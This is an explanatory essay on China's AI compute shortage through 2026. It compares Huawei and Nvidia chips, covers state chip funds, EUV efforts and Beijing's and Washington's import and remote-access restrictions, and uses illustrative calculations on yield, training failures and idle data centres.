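Epoch AI compares Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, with Nvidia's B300, which American rules keep out of China.

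| | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (thousand trillion low-precision operations per second) | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 144 | 288 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

If the assumed price of Huawei's chip is right, Nvidia's chip offers more than three times as much calculating speed per dollar, but no more memory speed per dollar. Training a model takes an enormous amount of calculation. In inference, which means running a finished model for users, memory speed is often the limit, because the chip has to read the model from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer word by word. Huawei's chips are therefore a poor choice for training but a reasonable one for some kinds of inference.

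Software widens the gap. Engineers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, which most AI software supports. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, although Huawei's older 910C chip outperforms those cards in most respects. The companies chose the Nvidia cards partly because their programs already ran on them.

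Companies that are willing to use Chinese chips often cannot get them. Tom's Hardware puts the 2026 supply of Chinese-designed AI chips at up to 3.5 million, including about a million from factories abroad, and demand at well over 5 million.

### Why Beijing wants them to switch

China's most serious reason for wanting domestic chips is that the United States could cut off its supply of foreign ones, as it has done before. In September 2020, American rules stopped TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from making chips for Huawei. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of the best AI chips and the machines that make them to all of China.

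Domestic chipmakers also need customers. Their software improves when thousands of engineers use it and report problems, but few will use it while they can get Nvidia's.

Suppose that switching to domestic chips costs a country 40 billion yuan a year in lost computing for three years, or 120 billion in total. If the foreign supply then stops, a country that has already switched gets 70 billion yuan a year more from its computers than one that has not, and this advantage lasts for five years. With p as the chance that the supply stops, switching pays if

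p × 350 > 120

so the chance has to be above 34 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a leader who thinks a cut-off is almost certain will accept a loss that his engineers find absurd.

The 350 billion counts as a benefit only if the domestic industry would not have grown anyway. In 2026 Chinese chipmakers could sell nearly everything they made. When the government blocks an H200 during such a shortage, the buyer cannot simply order a Huawei chip instead, so the country loses computing power and Huawei gains little. The Chinese government could reply that companies would drop their domestic orders if they could buy unlimited Nvidia chips. That is a good argument for limiting imports, but it does much less to justify leaving 600,000 chips in a warehouse.

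### What the chip funds bought

The central government has set up three funds to buy shares in chip companies. The first, in 2014, had about 139 billion yuan, and the second, in 2019, had about 204 billion. The third, in May 2024, had 344 billion, as much as the first two combined. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that the government was planning up to 500 billion yuan in further support. Local governments have also added large sums.

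Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) is the most notorious failure among the locally backed projects. Founded in November 2017 with the support of a district government in Wuhan, it planned to spend 128 billion yuan on making 14-nanometre chips and then denser, more advanced 7-nanometre ones. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was founded in 2000 and did not mass-produce 14-nanometre chips until 2019. HSMC's founders had almost no experience in the industry, and according to the Chinese press their company had paid in none of the capital it promised.

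HSMC nevertheless hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, and bought an advanced chipmaking machine from the Dutch company ASML. It held a ceremony to welcome the machine in December 2019, then within weeks pledged it to a bank as security for a loan of about 580 million yuan. By the summer of 2020 the district government was reporting that the project had run short of money. Early the next year HSMC, which had never made a commercial chip, told its remaining staff to leave.

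Local officials made this decision without the relevant information. An engineer at SMIC could have told them that the plan was implausible. Leaving decisions to local officials works only if they know something about the subject, and a district official with a central priority to fulfil and a promotion to win may not ask someone who does. In October 2020 the planning agency complained that companies with no experience, technology or talent were rushing into chips, and warned that it would hold their local backers responsible.

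Wuhan also produced one of the campaign's best results, Yangtze Memory Technologies. The company was founded there in 2016 with money from the first national fund and became a serious competitor to Samsung in the memory chips that phones use for storage. Its main corporate backer was Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked company that borrowed heavily to buy chip businesses and defaulted on its bonds in 2020.

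In July 2022 investigators detained Ding Wenwu, the president of the national fund, and several people from the company that managed its investments. Zhao Weiguo, Unigroup's former chairman, received a suspended death sentence in May 2025. The court found that he had taken state property worth about 470 million yuan and caused losses of about 890 million more. Together these sums equal about 0.2 percent of the 687 billion yuan in the three funds. Corrupt managers may have lost more through bad investments, but nobody has measured those losses.

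### Huawei, SMIC and the machines they lack

In August 2023 Huawei surprised American officials by releasing a phone whose main chip SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. SMIC did this without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. Only ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. SMIC's older machines use light with a much longer wavelength, so they have to print some layers in several passes. Each pass adds cost and has to line up almost perfectly with the one before.

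Such difficulties reduce the yield, the share of chips that work. A common approximation is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, an invented figure, about 26 per cent of chips measuring 6.65 square centimetres would work, compared with 45 per cent of chips measuring 4. Huawei made almost exactly this reduction in its logic chips between 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason was yield, because many of the larger chips reportedly came from TSMC and the smaller ones depend much more on SMIC.

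Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025, while Tom's Hardware gives 1.6 million. To compare companies, Epoch AI converts chips into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 of these and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power. The estimate's range allows for 6 per cent at most. Among other Chinese companies, Tom's Hardware counts about a million chips from Alibaba and Baidu and 300,000 from Cambricon.

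Memory limits Huawei even more than logic chips do. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 430,000 chips use Samsung HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in. Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. These numbers are based on press reports and guesses about smuggling, so the exact mix of memory is uncertain.

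Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips where a comparable Nvidia system joins 72. This takes a lot of electricity, which China can supply more easily than high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Beijing's hope of catching up in manufacturing depends on building its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype in early 2025. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei coordinated the companies and institutes involved, and some of the engineers worked under false names.

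The project resembles the Soviet atomic bomb programme in its secrecy, its clearly defined goal and its reliance on a foreign design. But unlike a bomb, which has to work only once, an EUV machine has to print thousands of wafers a day for years with very few defects. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and chips made with the technology did not go on sale until 2019. Chinese engineers can avoid some of ASML's mistakes, but Epoch AI does not expect China to succeed in producing such machines until after 2030.

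### How Beijing limited purchases of Nvidia chips

In April 2025 the United States blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with earlier American rules. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia then sold no H20 chips in China for a whole quarter. This was because the American ban was in force for most of that quarter and licences were slow to follow. Once Washington agreed to allow sales again, Beijing began to discourage purchases. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged security risks, which the company denied, and officials asked buyers why they could not use domestic chips.

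In September 2025 the regulator told companies to stop testing and ordering another chip designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to the *Financial Times*. Two months later, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use domestic AI chips. Those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips.

In December President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the much better H200. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) explains that the chips must pass through the United States so that the government can collect a 25 per cent tariff. Beijing was slow to approve purchases. CNA cites a July 2026 report that officials had told companies they could buy limited quantities for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prioritise Chinese chips for inference. By November several large internet companies had each received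 about 10,000.

Beijing's orders could keep most H200s out of the country, but the companies still wanted Nvidia's computing power and looked for it elsewhere. They bought gaming cards, rented data centres in South-east Asia and, in some cases, bought smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power.

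Chinese buyers wanted Nvidia's chips enough to pay steep premiums for them. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that a rack of B300 chips that sold for about $600,000 elsewhere fetched $2.8 million in China. Some of the difference pays for the risk of breaking the law, but the rest is the kind of price signal Hayek described. Officials could learn from these prices that the restrictions were expensive, without reading any company's report.

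Their decisions suggest that they did know. They allowed some H200s for training, where domestic chips are weakest, and steered companies towards Chinese chips for inference, where the loss is smaller. Arcesati calls this a "mix-and-match strategy". In September 2026 the industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 cards they planned to buy, and signalled that it might allow the purchases, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). This looks more like the minister who hears his engineers and overrules them than the one who never sees their report. Policymakers may still underestimate the loss, because prices reflect a shortage of chips better than they reflect months of software trouble.

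### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, officials encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that August that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The trouble helped delay the model, which DeepSeek had hoped to release in May, although preparing the data had also taken longer than expected.

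The reported problems were instability, slow connections between chips and weaker software. Instability matters much more in training, because thousands of chips have to work together and one failure can stop them all. If each of n chips has a chance f of failing on a given day, the chance of a day without a failure is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a training run uses 10,000 chips and each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, the run has a 37 per cent chance of getting through the day without a failure. If each chip's chance of failing is one in 1,000, the run's chance falls below 0.01 per cent, and it stops about ten times a day. Engineers save their progress and restart, so each failure loses some time rather than the whole run, but the losses add up. In inference, a failed server usually interrupts only the few users it was serving.

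DeepSeek was able to go back to Nvidia, so the government's encouragement was not an absolute order. The company lost several months to the campaign before acting on its engineers' experience rather than the government's wishes.

More than a year after the failure, Chinese companies are trying again. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* says that DeepSeek is reportedly working with Huawei on the first and most demanding stage of training its next model. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on its own chips. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible. If several such models prove competitive, Beijing's pressure will look much more sensible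 than it did in 2025.

### The American rule of November 2026

Chinese companies had been able to train on Nvidia's best chips without importing them by renting computers abroad. On 19 November 2026 the United States restricted this too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips based on American technology in any data centre in the world that provides a significant amount of computing to a company headquartered in China. The agency says it wants to stop these companies from using the chips to train advanced models. It exempts systems that recommend products or videos, which it considers less dangerous.

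The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A company can run many useful models on 760 H100s, but frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain licences, so the full effect will not appear before mid-February 2027.

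The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, citing people familiar with the companies, that US restrictions could delay new models from Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot rents most of its computing abroad and expects the time between major models to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses that access completely. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until the middle of 2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the rule could push the release into 2027.

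Z.ai was already late, however, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at stopping distillation. Similar safeguards slowed Moonshot, which reportedly began to distil models from Google and Meta instead. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3. Chip policy therefore does not explain the whole delay, and the forecast of longer intervals for Moonshot depends on Washington refusing the licences.

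Nvidia had also begun to limit this business before the rule appeared. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* relays a report that Nvidia told data-centre partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to customers outside China under new contracts.

### Millions of cards and a new budget

The RTX Pro 5500, which American rules allow Nvidia to sell to China, became more attractive to Chinese companies as their other options became more limited. It costs about $11,000 and has 84 gigabytes of memory, but it lacks the fast connections that let better chips work together. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that companies including ByteDance linked many of the cards and found in early tests that the linked cards could train small models.

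Reported Chinese orders rose from more than 3 million cards to about 6 million and then to more than 10 million. Nvidia planned to make about 6 million over one to two years. The Standard reports that buyers expected to receive only about 1 per cent of a 6-million-card order within four months. Stockton's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* gives the number expected by the end of 2027 as 700,000.

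The size of the orders probably reflects the shortage as much as the companies' needs. A company that wants 100,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order has reason to ask for a million. Firms in the Soviet-style economies that Kornai described exaggerated their needs for the same reason. Beijing has also not clearly agreed to allow millions of the cards into the country.

China's largest technology companies are now moving money from Nvidia to domestic suppliers. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic chips. Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes, though none of the three had settled on an amount. Huawei, Cambricon and the companies' own chip businesses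 stand to benefit.

The Chinese government had wanted this shift for years, but the US government did more to speed it up than any Chinese directive. Domestic suppliers may not be able to meet the new demand, because the American rule also narrowed Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories. TSMC suspended some of their advanced orders in November. Sources told Reuters that total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies would slow, and Alibaba said it might lower its long-term target for data centres. Companies may therefore not spend some of the money that would have gone to Nvidia.

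### Which government caused which shortage

| Problem | Washington's part | Beijing's part | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s stuck in Hong Kong | Allowed sales, with a tariff | Withheld approval for large imports | None reported |
| No legal supply of B300s | Banned their sale | None | None |
| Less computing to rent abroad | Requires licences | None | Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers |
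| Few RTX Pro 5500s | Blocked better chips, so demand for this one rose | Has not clearly approved bulk imports | Nvidia cannot make enough |
| Too few advanced chips from SMIC | Restricted the machines it can buy | None | Low yields |
| DeepSeek's failed training run | Made Nvidia chips scarcer | Encouraged it to use Huawei's | Faults in Huawei's chips and software |
| Z.ai's late model | May delay it further | None reported | Safeguards against distillation |

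US export controls cause most of the shortage, because they block both the best chips and the machines China would need to make equivalents. Beijing has contributed to it most clearly by refusing H200s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029, which suggests how much the country could lose by refusing them all.

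Each American restriction makes Chinese leaders think another is more likely, so accepting slower domestic chips looks wiser. The November rule seems to prove them right about dependence on foreign technology, but it also exposes a weakness in their policy. By keeping H200s out, Beijing left companies more dependent on renting chips in places such as Malaysia, and the United States could cut off that access from a distance. H200s installed in China would keep working even if Washington changed its export policy.

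### Idle data centres in a country short of chips

In early 2022 the central government approved a plan to move computing to places with cheap land and electricity. It named eight hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou in the north and west. A national plan the following year set a target for the country's total computing power in 2025. After ChatGPT appeared, local governments and companies with little experience of AI rushed to build data centres. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that they had announced more than 500 projects in two years, and cited Chinese press estimates that up to 80 per cent of the new capacity was unused. In July 2025 Reuters reported that new centres were typically using 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity.

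Some of these centres were too small to train leading models and too far away to serve users quickly. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip to a centre 2,000 kilometres away takes at least 20 milliseconds. This delay hardly matters for training, but it does for services that must respond immediately. After DeepSeek released a good large model for free, many developers also stopped training their own and wanted computing power for inference instead.

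Local officials had little reason to foresee any of this. A building with a thousand chips raised local investment and counted towards the national total, whether or not anyone used it. An official could report its capacity on the day it opened, before anyone knew whether it would have customers. Some developers seem to have been more interested in the cheap land, loans and electricity that came with an AI project than in the project itself. Here the central government did lose local information, because it asked for computing power and measured how much was installed rather than how much was used.

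The central government also corrected the mistake fairly quickly. Reuters found that developers had cancelled more than 100 projects in the 18 months before July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. The planning agency began a national review, required new projects to show that they had a power supply and would reach a minimum level of use, and barred local governments from taking part in small data centres. The government also planned a network through which idle data centres could sell spare capacity. Chinese business journalists had been free to write about the empty buildings, which embarrassed localities more than the leadership, so the central government had a source of information besides its own officials.

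Building the sales network is harder than ordering the review. Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) lists mismatched power supplies, incompatible technology and institutional inefficiency among the obstacles. Programs written for Nvidia's chips must be changed to run on Huawei's, so a customer cannot simply move to whichever centre has spare capacity.

This is why a country can have idle data centres and still lack computing power for training. If ten cities each own 1,000 chips of various makes and half of the chips are idle, a laboratory that needs 5,000 identical chips in one place cannot use any of the 5,000 spare ones. Timing also explains part of the contradiction, since most reports of idle capacity date from 2025. In early 2025 the rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen by more than half from its peak, but by late 2026 companies were paying three times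 the previous year's price for H200 servers. Some of the idle centres have probably found customers since.

A remote site can work if it is large enough. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in one of the planned western hubs, in Inner Mongolia, that cost an estimated $6.4 billion and houses Huawei chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. It has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The H200s in Hong Kong would be enough to fill the Inner Mongolia site more than seven times.

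### How much of the world's computing power China has

The best recent comparison is Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate that 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives a similar American share, around 75 per cent in 2025.

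Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by owner instead of location, and estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Neither figure measures all the computing Chinese companies could use, because they also rented chips in other countries from other owners. The November rule should reduce the amount of computing they rent this way.

The Chinese figures are also less reliable than the American ones. China discloses little about its data centres, so the Federal Reserve (2026) advises treating a count based on verified Chinese systems as a lower bound. Estimates of chip smuggling alone differ by more than a factor of five.

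China's share of the world's computing power, now around a tenth, will probably fall unless the country imports more chips or its factories improve much faster than expected. Huawei, its largest chip designer, adds less than 4 per cent as much computing power each year as Nvidia. At the end of 2025, smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s made up about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total equivalent to about 2 million H100s. Huawei's production in 2026 would raise that to nearly 3 million. On these rough figures, releasing the H200s in Hong Kong would increase the country's computing power by about a fifth.
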